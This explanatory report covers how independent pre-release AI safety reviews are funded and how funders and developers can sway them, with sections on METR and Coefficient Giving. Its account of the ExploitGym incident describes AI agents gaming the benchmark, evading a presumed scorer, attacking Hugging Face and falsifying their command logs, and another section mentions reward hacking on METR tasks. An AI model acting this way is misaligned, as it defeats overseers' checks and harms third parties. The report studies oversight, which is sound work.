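# Philanthropic and government funding for independent AI safety research and pre-release review

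## What a pre-release review is and how its funding can affect its findings

In a pre-release review, people outside the company that built a new AI model test the model and its safeguards before the public can use it. The developers are the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Most of the outside evaluators are small non-profits or government testing centres. They try to find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, whether it deceives its users, and whether a determined person could get round the developer's safeguards.

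The field is small, with a few hundred full-time staff at the end of 2025, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). Developers have so far taken part voluntarily, but an Illinois law will require large developers to undergo yearly outside audits from 2028, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). Six US companies also promised outside audits in a voluntary accord with the White House in September 2026. More reviews will need more money, which now comes from charitable donors, governments and the developers themselves, all of whom have some interest in what the evaluators find.

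### The steps and what they cost

A review begins with an agreement on which version of the model the evaluator will test, for which dangers and over how many days, and on what the evaluator may say afterwards. Brundage and colleagues found that developers and evaluators nearly always negotiate these contracts individually and keep them confidential. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes some contract excerpts, which bind the evaluator to secrecy about almost any non-public information it learns. Negotiating the contract takes up lawyers' and managers' time on both sides. An embedded assessment, in which evaluators work inside the developer with access to its internal models and records, requires agreement on more issues. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) lists access rights, the handling of secrets,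 conflicts of interest and protection from lawsuits, and suggests template contracts so that the two sides need not start from scratch each time.

Next, the developer has to give the evaluator access to the model. In the simplest case, the evaluator sends prompts over the internet to an unreleased version and reads the answers, which is easy to arrange. Evaluators often also need a version with the safeguards switched off, so that refusals do not hide what the model can do, or the running record of the model's reasoning. OpenAI has given each of these to some evaluators. Deeper access takes up engineers' and security staff's time, which the developer may find hard to spare, and raises the risk of leaks. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) adds that an evaluator who works with several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from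 one to another. For an embedded assessment, the developer may also have to pay for background checks, laptops it manages, supervised rooms and escorts.

Testing requires skilled labour and computing. Brundage and colleagues allow a few weeks to a few months for the lightest audit they describe, and months or longer for a moderately thorough one. The embedded assessments of 2026 were shorter, but they examined internal systems and an incident rather than a model about to be released. One person from METR, a US non-profit evaluator, spent three weeks at Anthropic, and a team from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI.

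Computing costs vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that running SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming problems, costs thousands of dollars on some models, which is a lot for a university group that wants to compare many of them. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the results of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. They found that for several of the benchmarks, about ten well-chosen questions could replace the full set at 1 to 3% of the cost. This method helps with fixed lists of questions, but much less with testing in which a specialist spends two weeks trying to break a safeguard.

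The evaluator then reports privately to the developer, which checks the draft for factual errors, asks the evaluator to remove sensitive passages, and may fix the problems the evaluator found. OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to make such fixes before publication, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. This stage also takes staff time, and neither side can predict well how much. METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI but extended the visit to six to clear up questions and fill gaps in earlier versions of their report.

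Publication comes last, and it can range from a bare statement that a review took place to a long report with the evidence. Somebody has to write the report, check it for legal problems and screen it for material that would help an attacker. The contract matters most at this stage. Under the contract excerpts that OpenAI released, evaluators need written approval before they publish, and the outputs of any unreleased model are confidential. An evaluator who wants to publish before the release date therefore needs OpenAI's consent for practically every result. OpenAI says this check is meant to protect confidentiality and ensure factual accuracy.

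### Who might pay, and what they might want

The developer is the obvious payer, since its product creates the need for the test. OpenAI offers all its outside assessors compensation, as money or free use of its models, and states that payment never depends on the result. Some assessors decline the compensation. Developers want much of what anyone would want from a review. Frontier Model Forum (2025), the industry's own body, lists as aims testing safety claims by methods other than the developer's and adding capacity that the developer lacks, and a company would rather learn of a dangerous flaw before release than after. But a developer also has a launch date and competitors, and it benefits financially from a report that finds no problems.

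Foundations that give money to prevent catastrophes have no product to sell and want to hear of dangers early. But they may favor alarming results over dull ones, because a donor who already believes that AI could cause mass deaths may find them more useful.

Governments want several things at once. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), whose members are nine countries and the European Union, says it aims for both trust in advanced AI and confident adoption of it. A defence ministry will care more about weapons and cyberattacks, and a government seeking AI investment has a reason not to embarrass AI companies.

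The remaining option is a common pool funded by several payers. An independent administrator appoints the reviewers and pays them from the pool. Contributors could include developers, through a levy, or insurers, who have good reason to want accurate reviews because they lose money when anyone misjudges a risk.

### The six channels of influence

Any of these payers can get a convenient result without asking for a false one. A funder or developer can bias a review in six ways. The examples are invented.

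1. Choice of question: someone with an interest in the result decides which dangers the evaluator looks at. A developer commissions a test of whether its model gives bomb-making advice, and leaves out hacking, where it knows the model is strong.
2. Choice of evaluator: the payer picks a reviewer it expects to be lenient. Two firms bid for a review, and the developer hires the one whose last five reports found nothing serious.
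3. Access: whoever holds the model limits what the evaluator can see, or for how long. An evaluator asks for three weeks with an unfiltered model and gets four days with the filtered one.
4. Publication: a funder or developer delays, cuts or blocks the report. A ministry pays for a test and holds back the findings until it has signed a contract with the developer.
5. Renewal of money: an evaluator softens or sharpens its findings to please whoever will decide on the next payment. A group that lives on yearly grants from a donor worried about catastrophe finds little danger in a new model, and puts that result in an appendix.
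6. The staff's own prospects: individual reviewers think about their next job. A tester who has applied to work at the developer marks a borderline finding as minor.

Paying evaluators from some other source weakens several of these channels but barely changes the developer's control over access, because the developer still holds the model. Brundage and colleagues point out that evaluators who need a developer's cooperation for the next model may feel pressure to avoid findings that would jeopardize that cooperation. Kalkar and colleagues say developers largely control what gets assessed, who does the testing, who pays and what the public sees, and that some have also set very short deadlines.

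The form of the funding also matters. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) classes a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control for as long as it runs, but free credits from a provider as only partly under the evaluator's control, because the provider may withdraw them. Staff's job prospects can also create a conflict of interest, which other fields have addressed by law. For example, US law imposes a one-year ban on certain senior bank examiners taking paid work at banks they have supervised.

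### What medicine has found about sponsors

The best evidence that a sponsor's money shifts findings comes from medicine, where companies have long paid for trials of their own products and most published trials name their funder. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review from Cochrane, which summarises medical evidence, covered 75 papers that each compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* puts the number of trials in those papers at more than 8,000.

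The reviewers pooled the comparisons as risk ratios. Each ratio is the share of company-sponsored studies with a given feature divided by the share of other studies with it, so a ratio of 1 means no difference.

| Feature of the study | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy result favours the product | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Overall conclusion favours the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
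| Harms result favours the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusion agrees with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |

A ratio of 1.27 means that if 50 in every 100 studies with other sponsors favoured a product, 63 or 64 in every 100 company-sponsored studies would favour it. Cochrane graded the evidence as moderate for efficacy results, low for conclusions and very low for harms.

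Poor trial methods do not explain the gap. Company-sponsored studies were no worse at assigning patients to treatments at random, following them up or reporting the outcomes they had measured. They were better at blinding, which means keeping patients or staff from knowing who gets which treatment, so a reader who checked only the methods would have missed the bias. Some of the bias is in the write-up, because the sponsored studies' conclusions matched their own results less often. Some probably enters earlier, in the choice of what to test against what. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview in which most company-funded trials compared the drug with a placebo, another drug from the same company or a different dose of itself, rather than with a competitor's product. In a Medical Xpress account (2017), Lisa Bero, one of the Cochrane reviewers,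 named the framing of questions, selective reporting and "spin" among the routes of influence. The first two correspond closely to choice of question and publication.

Even within medicine, the evidence has limits. Sponsors were not randomly assigned to studies, and companies may prefer to fund trials of products that already look likely to work, which would raise the ratio without anyone distorting the results. The review also doesn't estimate how much sponsorship inflates a drug's measured benefit, because the data in the 19 papers that looked at this differed too much to pool. The effect also varies by field. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) describes a study of 206 papers on milk, juice and soft drinks in which the odds of a favourable outcome were four to eight times higher when the maker had paid for the research. In surgery, *Association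 of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* reports that five of eleven studies found a link with sponsorship.

How much of this evidence applies to AI is a matter of judgement. A developer has more leverage than a drug company in one respect, because researchers can usually obtain a drug that is already on the market, whereas an unreleased model is available only from its maker. Other differences suggest that funding may have less influence in AI. Cochrane's company-sponsored group includes trials that companies ran themselves, which resemble a developer's in-house testing more than an outside review. Once a model is public, other people can also rerun many of the tests within days and expose a flattering result, while a drug trial can take years to repeat. The biggest mismatch is that a pre-release review looks for harm, and Cochrane had four papers on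 harm, with a confidence interval wide enough to fit an effect in either direction. It is therefore reasonable to expect company money to bias AI findings in the company's favour, but it would be a mistake to use 1.27 as the size of that bias.

There is much less evidence on how government and charity funding affects findings. Cochrane put every sponsor other than industry into a single comparison group, so these figures cannot show whether foundation-funded or ministry-funded studies have a slant of their own.

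### Independence and quality

Adan and colleagues call an evaluation independent when the evaluators can use their own judgement on methods and interpretation, and can report what they find, without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies their computing and other infrastructure. An independent evaluation can still be wrong. Adan and colleagues consider separately whether an evaluation is good enough for its purpose, which they call adequacy.

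OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a result that nearly went wrong for reasons unrelated to money. METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete reliably, measured by how long they take a human. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. People then read through the model's successes and found that in some it had exploited a loophole in the task or the scoring instead of doing the work. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. Any evaluator can make this kind of error, whoever pays, and catching it takes staff time that somebody has to fund.

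Too small a budget can make a review understate how dangerous a model is. When the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested models on simulated cyberattacks, raising the allowance from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%, and scores were still rising at 100 million. Even an independent evaluator acting in good faith would have underestimated the danger if it could afford only the smaller allowance. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) proposes that readers treat a safety evaluation like any other experiment and ask what it measured and which claims that supports. Both questions apply equally to a review funded by a foundation.

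A reviewer who depends on the developer can still be right. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, OpenAI tried to estimate the most harm a malicious user could do by retraining it, and invited outsiders to criticise the method. The outsiders found gaps even though OpenAI had set the question and supplied the material, and their advice changed the final procedure, according to OpenAI's 2025 account of its external testing.

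A step that improves the quality of a review can also make it less independent. OpenAI now gives evaluators guidance on how to get the best performance out of its models, and asks those who test capabilities to run at least a baseline through Codex, its own coding agent. Evaluators who do so are less likely to underrate the model, but they also take part of their method from the company under review.

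## METR: a reviewer funded by donations that refuses developers' payments

METR accepts free use of developers' models but none of their money, and donors pay for nearly all of its work. Its staff worked inside both Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026. Its record therefore helps to show which of the six channels of influence remain when developers don't pay the reviewer.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. It tries to find out whether the agents' developers are on track to lose control of them.

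### From ARC Evals to METR

METR began as ARC Evals, a team at the non-profit Alignment Research Center. The team announced in September 2023 that it would become a separate organisation and took its present name that December, according to METR's *Updates*. By then it had tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, and some people were calling it an auditor.

METR rejected the label and described the early tests as research collaborations, or informal pilots of what an audit might involve. Its staff had worked under confidentiality agreements, with neither a right nor a duty to tell anyone outside the companies what they found. Nobody had formally agreed that the results would affect the decision to release a model. METR also said it had lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation. None of these reasons concerned money. METR has never taken payment from a developer for an evaluation,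 but it still did not think the early tests amounted to oversight.

At the time, METR mainly wanted to develop testing methods that governments, companies or other evaluators could use. It has since become a regular reviewer itself. In 2026 it published pre-release evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test their most capable internal models for its first Frontier Risk Report, in May, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026).

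### Who pays, and whose money METR refuses

METR's first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative at the conference organisation TED. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) reports a total of about $38 million for Canary, a joint project with the research institute RAND to build and use tests for dangerous capabilities. About $17 million of this was for METR.

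METR's fundraising has grown quickly. In November 2025, METR (2025) told donors that each of its main lines of work could use about $5 million well in the coming year. By August 2026, it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, more than four times its share of the Audacious grant. Donors may spread a commitment over several years, so this is not an annual budget.

The many other supporters METR names include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, the Sijbrandij Foundation, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and funds that pool many people's gifts, such as those of Longview Philanthropy. Having many donors protects an evaluator only if it could keep operating after losing any one of them. METR's list does not include amounts, so an outsider cannot tell whether METR could.

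METR also receives money from two public bodies. The UK's AI Security Institute funds METR and works with it as a partner. The European AI Office, the European Commission's body for overseeing the most capable models, has a technical assistance contract with METR for advice on assessing the risk of losing control of AI. METR describes the contract as a small part of its income, but it means that METR advises a regulator of the companies whose cooperation it needs.

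METR has not accepted funding from AI companies. Its *Why donate?* says that it also turns away donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". Without the words "at the direction of", a wealthy employee could still steer money to METR through a fund that someone else administers. An earlier, less strict appeal to donors said that METR was open to gifts from individual employees of AI companies, except senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts made up less than half of its funding. Under that rule, people with salaries and shares from the companies under review could have supplied nearly half the budget.

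METR does accept free access to models and free tokens, for which developers normally charge. It says the quantity is significant and that it uses them for evaluations, research and engineering. Free tokens for testing a developer's own unreleased model are a form of access, but those for METR's everyday programming are much closer to a gift, because they save it money it would otherwise have to raise. METR publishes no running total, though it did estimate the value of what it used in its investigation at OpenAI.

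### Ties other than money

Refusing payments does not prevent conflicts of interest that arise from friendships, shared offices or job offers. Under METR's policy, a conflict exists when a reasonable outsider would trust the assessment materially less if METR published every tie, whether or not the reviewer feels impartial. For example, a METR researcher who shared a house with an Anthropic engineer could be entirely fair to Anthropic and still have a conflict, if sensible readers would discount the findings on learning of the arrangement. Trivial ties, such as having once sat on a conference panel together, do not count because the loss of trust must be material. METR says that it mitigates conflicts where it can and discloses the rest in its reports.

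METR applies the test to its own staff, so the result depends heavily on whom it imagines as the outsider. It has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre, Constellation, with some of those employees. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes this disclosure and argues that it understates the problem. An accountant who had lived with or dated someone at the audited company would generally count as conflicted, and Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw from work on Anthropic if it followed the same rules.

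Other outsiders worry about the donors instead. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that some evaluators had been attacked for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has taken a strong interest in AI's dangers. A reader with that concern would expect METR to exaggerate risks, while Gyges would expect it to go easy on Anthropic. The same disclosure could satisfy one of them but not the other.

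### The investigation of OpenAI's agents

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills on a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Many made contact anyway, and hundreds of them later attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

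OpenAI agreed to let METR investigate together with Redwood Research, another non-profit. Two METR employees and one Redwood researcher did the work during three visits to OpenAI's premises and published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August. METR took no payment but used free credits worth about $400,000.

The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an improvised message board hidden in a cache of the system that supplied their software packages. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The trouble started when agents got stuck on broken tasks and looked for ways to cheat. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30 to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken into through the specified flaw. Within hours, the agents had worked out how the benchmark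 generates its flags, which gave them the right answer to any task.

The agents did not simply submit the flag, because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the flag improperly. OpenAI had not implemented this check, but the agents spent days trying to defeat it and attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. Some learned to falsify the record of their own commands. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those examined, contained such falsifications, and the ones METR noticed were all small, obvious tests. METR found only rare signs that agents wanted to deceive people rather than the automated scorer.

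#### How much METR saw

METR and Redwood eventually received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could not run the internal model behind roughly 95% of the agents involved, and OpenAI said it had blocked its own researchers from using it too. They also could not search OpenAI's systems directly, so they relied on OpenAI to supply the data they requested.

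At first OpenAI supplied much less. The investigators began with about 80 selected transcripts and received some 200 more during the first visit. They wrote in their first draft that they could not draw confident conclusions because they did not know how complete the data were. After the second visit they tried to trace 15 messages about the attack to the agents that wrote them, and found the author among their transcripts in only three cases. OpenAI repeated the exercise with about 300 messages and could trace roughly a quarter. It then used a simple search for agents that had accessed the message board to assemble 1,196 transcripts, and invited the investigators back a third time. METR estimates that the final data cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

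METR had told OpenAI it was willing to publish based on the smaller set, as long as it could describe the gaps. This probably gave METR some leverage, since a report that warned of missing evidence would have been awkward for OpenAI. But OpenAI also had its own reasons to want a fuller analysis. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says the outside assessment informed its own.

The volume of material also weakened the review. More than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, were too much for three people to read in six days, so they delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. METR caught it making errors and taking on the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and could not rule out that it had lied. Donations would not have solved this within six days, though a longer visit might have helped.

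#### What OpenAI kept out

OpenAI's influence was greatest over the choice of questions. It set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the unsanctioned message boards that agents had been using in training since May and the part of a break-in to OpenAI's own systems that took place after 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions they had and whether they tried to conceal their actions. OpenAI asked for the one on whether the benchmark had contributed to the misbehaviour. METR's answer, that impossible tasks drive agents to look for ways to cheat, is well supported, but it also shifts some attention from the model to the test. The agreement did not cover whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced such behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate or how well OpenAI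 had responded.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published text, although METR had secured the right to describe the general scope and terms of the work. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and METR paraphrased others. OpenAI also cut some numbers and details of how it had trained and used the main model. According to METR, OpenAI made no other cuts that mattered to the conclusions, except those noted in the text.

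The published facts are embarrassing for OpenAI, but METR hardly criticises the company. METR couldn't judge OpenAI's security or its response, because the agreement excluded both, and it thanks OpenAI several times for its openness. OpenAI commented on the drafts' structure, emphasis and tone as well as their accuracy, and METR made edits in response. In a footnote, METR says it knew its work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and that such considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. METR stands by its substantive claims.

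This unusually candid admission suggests that even an evaluator that takes no fees from developers faces the pressure Brundage and colleagues describe to stay on good terms with a developer whose cooperation it will need again.

### The review of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page report on the risks from its models between February and July. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". METR gave its opinion of that estimate on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

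The three reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they call their review relatively lightweight. The contract was worse than OpenAI's in one respect, because Anthropic could veto the whole review as well as redact any part of it.

The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but they disagreed with Anthropic about the reason. They thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or to its training of the models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. If they are right, the case for low risk will weaken as the models become more capable, unless Anthropic's safeguards and methods improve too.

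Anthropic made no redactions to the review. Jurkovic and colleagues say that they reworded and clarified some points after Anthropic commented, but did not change their conclusions. The internal report contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led the reviewers to believe that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers cannot see these examples, so they have to rely on METR's judgment of how serious they are.

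Gyges had argued a month earlier that METR could not be a meaningful check on Anthropic. The October review counts against the argument that social ties stop METR from criticising the company in public. It does not address Gyges's other arguments, that METR has too few staff and that it has authority over Anthropic only as long as Anthropic permits. Anthropic also held a veto, so the fact that it allowed one harsh review does not show whether it would have allowed a harsher one, such as a finding that the risk was high.

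#### Agreement with the conclusion, criticism of the argument

METR had reached a similar judgment in May 2026, when it reviewed another part of Anthropic's previous risk report, on the danger that AI could automate AI research. METR (2026) accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was low but judged the evidence for it inadequate. In November it returned to the subject in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

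METR may have reported what it believed in these reviews. But an evaluator that depends on a developer's goodwill would publish much the same reviews, because it would find it easier to fault the developer's reasoning than to declare its models dangerous. The reviews are evidence against the suspicion that donors who fear catastrophe are paying for alarming verdicts, since METR agreed three times that the risk was low. If donors influence METR, they more likely affect which subjects it studies. It works mostly on loss of control and much less on problems such as fraud or discrimination.

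The terms improved during the autumn. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have access similar to that of employees and would publish its risk assessments. METR saw extensive internal data for the November review. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could tell readers whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. METR used this new right immediately in the companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Deeper access gave METR better evidence for its conclusions, but also meant that more of it was confidential.

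### What the policy costs

The first difficulty with relying on donations is hiring. To judge a developer's safety argument, METR needs people who understand how companies train the newest models, and those people can usually get jobs at the companies. METR has told donors that it competes with developers for staff, that the developers' pay was rising steeply and that its fundraising limited its recruitment. It now advertises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs" on its *Careers* page. So when developers raise salaries, METR has to ask donors for more money.

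Donors seem willing to fund METR for now. The $71 million in commitments came on top of the earlier grants, and METR credits its donors for a run of hires in the first half of 2026, including researchers from leading doctoral programmes and an experienced chief operating officer. It is less clear that donations could support several evaluators at once, or that donors would keep giving if AI became a less fashionable cause. The ban on gifts from developers' employees also excludes many people who have both money and a close interest in AI safety.

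METR's dependence on access is harder to fix, because more money would not end it. The $400,000 in free credits for the OpenAI investigation equals about 0.6% of the commitments METR had just raised, so METR could have paid for them itself. But it also relied on OpenAI for things it could not buy: the transcripts, an increase in the limit on how fast it could use the model from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million, and a version without the filters that block questions about hacking, which METR calls crucial to the work.

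Developers also need some confidence in METR, since deep access exposes their secrets. In August 2026 METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key it used for publicly available models and had later probed its systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. METR's donors also have to pay for security good enough to protect developers' unreleased work.

Anthropic says that an independent evaluator should hold no shares in the company it evaluates and should not depend on that company financially or operationally. METR's funding rules meet most of the financial part of this standard. METR has little control over the operational part, because a developer that dislikes a review can decline to arrange the next one.

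## Coefficient Giving and other foundations concerned with worst-case outcomes

METR's fundraising shows that donors will pay for one respected evaluator. A programme that reviewed every major model before release would need several teams and reliable funding for years. The most likely donors are the few foundations that practise worst-case philanthropy, which is giving aimed at preventing AI catastrophes such as mass-casualty attacks or a loss of human control. The largest could easily afford such a programme. But some of these donors' wealth, and most of the new money they expect soon, is in shares of the companies the evaluators would review.

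### The funders and how they choose

Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is by far the largest of these foundations. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna started it, and their foundation, Good Ventures, still supplies most of the money. Coefficient looks for causes where a dollar will help others most, and funds work on malaria and farm animals as well as AI. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) reports that it gave more than $1 billion across all causes in 2025, including over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures. *Grantmaking for AI safety*, by 80,000 Hours, puts the AI safety part at over $400 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion planned for 2026. (80,000 Hours is a careers charity that gets most of its own money from Coefficient.) By comparison, *Philanthropy’s Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International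 AI Institution* (Harris and Deb, 2024) estimated from public records that US private foundations gave a little over $300 million to AI programmes of every kind from 2018 to 2023.

Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient who posts online as lukeprog, described three routes to a grant in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026). Some applicants send in proposals, often in response to a published call. Existing recipients get renewals, and Coefficient tries to expand the best of them. Increasingly, staff identify a gap in the field, recruit a founder and help them start an organisation. The organisations Muehlhauser would like to see include more specialised third-party auditors. In AI safety, staff rely more on their judgement of the people and the plan than on cost-effectiveness calculations.

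The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) aims to improve humanity's chances of long-term survival, and its money comes mainly from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. SFF's 2025 round totaled $34.3 million, with 86% (about $30 million) going to AI safety, according to Longterm Wiki, a machine-compiled reference site whose figures are best treated as approximate. Six to twelve temporary recommenders assess the applicants, and an algorithm turns their separate preferences into grants. The writer Scott Alexander, who has been a recommender, said in a comment on Muehlhauser's post that recommenders investigate for a month or two. Because they are temporary, an evaluator would risk less by offending one of them than by offending its permanent contact at a foundation.

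Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors on catastrophic risks and runs pooled funds for them. Such advisers may need a donor's approval for each grant, and 80,000 Hours warns that donors tend to know less about the field than professional staff and care more about whether a grant excites them. Schmidt Sciences, founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, supports science more broadly and funds AI safety research as part of that, largely through calls for proposals. Both give far less to AI safety than Coefficient does, and according to 80,000 Hours, no other funder in the field is close to its size.

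The newest donors made their money from AI. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and many of the company's staff own valuable shares. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, has hundreds of billions of dollars and has made "AI resilience" one of its main areas. If the foundation paid for a review of an OpenAI model, that would be much the same as OpenAI paying for it.

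*What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* estimates that only 30 to 60 people direct the field's grants. An evaluator that one large foundation turns down therefore has few other funders to approach.

### Two large grants

Coefficient gave about $36 million to Redwood Research in November 2025 (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). The following summer, a Redwood researcher joined METR's investigation at OpenAI. Coefficient could not have foreseen this when it made the grant, but Redwood was able to help at short notice because it already employed suitable staff. This is a good reason to fund evaluators in advance. A donor who paid for each investigation separately would have to approve a plan and a budget every time, and would gain influence over both.

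Coefficient still had a stake in what the investigators found. Berger told Smith that recent progress in AI had made Coefficient's early bets on safety "look quite prescient". A donor who has warned of a danger for ten years looks wiser when somebody finds it, and grantees know this without being told.

The second grant, more than four times as large, is for Resolution, formerly called Sequent, which works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Resolution does not review models for release. Coefficient promised it $160 million, $108 million of it unconditionally and $52 million depending on successful hiring and computing needs. The process took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation.

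None of the $52 million depends on what Resolution discovers. Resolution plans to use the grant either to make progress on alignment or to find evidence that alignment is hard, so a discouraging result should not reduce its funding. But the grant's conditions reward growth, and if Resolution hires quickly to obtain the rest of the money, it will have a larger payroll to cover when the grant runs out. Coefficient is its only initial funder, though Resolution hopes to attract others once it has results.

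#### What conditions and renewal do to an evaluator

An unrestricted grant, which a recipient may spend on any of its work, lets the evaluator choose its own questions. 80,000 Hours lists other options, such as paying for only part of the recipient's work, promising more money if it reaches certain milestones, or funding the same team for a different project. A funder that paid only for tests for biological weapons risks, for example, would determine which dangers the evaluator looks at. Milestones can do more damage, depending on what they measure. Counting completed reviews would encourage haste, and counting serious flaws found would encourage exaggeration. Hiring targets like Resolution's are much safer, although somebody must still decide whether the hiring has been good enough.

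Grantmakers also influence recipients without setting any conditions. Julian Hazell, then at Coefficient, suggested that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, start a training fellowship. The institute had considered the idea before, but his advice and a Coefficient grant persuaded it to go ahead. The fellowship may well have been a good idea, but an evaluator could just as easily change its testing plans after a remark from the person who handles its grant. 80,000 Hours tells new grantmakers that applicants may treat a grantmaker's passing thoughts as conditions.

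The pressure is greatest when a grant comes up for renewal, because staff may lose their jobs if the funder declines. Epoch AI's *Funders* shows how dependent a recipient can become. Epoch AI is a non-profit that measures AI progress and has evaluated models for Google DeepMind and xAI. The page lists gifts of $70,000 or more. Those from Coefficient since June 2022 total about $47.8 million, and all the others with a stated amount total about $2.2 million, so Coefficient has supplied roughly 96% of this money. Before accepting a contract, Epoch asks whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it can publish. This protects individual reports, but if Coefficient stopped funding it, Epoch would have to shrink drastically or find the money elsewhere. Contracts with developers, which it already accepts, might be the quickest replacement.

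Coefficient itself similarly depends on a donor, Good Ventures. 80,000 Hours notes that Good Ventures has stopped funding some causes that Coefficient's staff had chosen.

### What a programme would cost

The budget of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is a starting point for a cost estimate. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher and the first author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, launched AVERI in January 2026 to promote outside audits and develop standards for them, but it does not conduct audits itself. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, reported that AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff over two years. The full $13 million comes to about $464,000 per person per year, including overheads.

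This example assumes that the six companies in the White House accord each release three major models a year, and that six testers spend eight weeks on each model, which is within Brundage and colleagues' range for their lightest audit. It also assumes that the programme needs one other employee for every tester, to develop new tests, protect developers' secrets, handle contracts and manage the staff. For computing, it uses a figure of $400,000, the value of the free credits that METR needed for its investigation at OpenAI.

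| Item | Calculation | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Testers | 18 reviews × 6 people × 8 weeks, or about 20 full-time staff | $9.3 million |
| Other staff | 20 people | $9.3 million |
| Computing | 18 × $400,000 | $7.2 million |
| Total | | $25.8 million |

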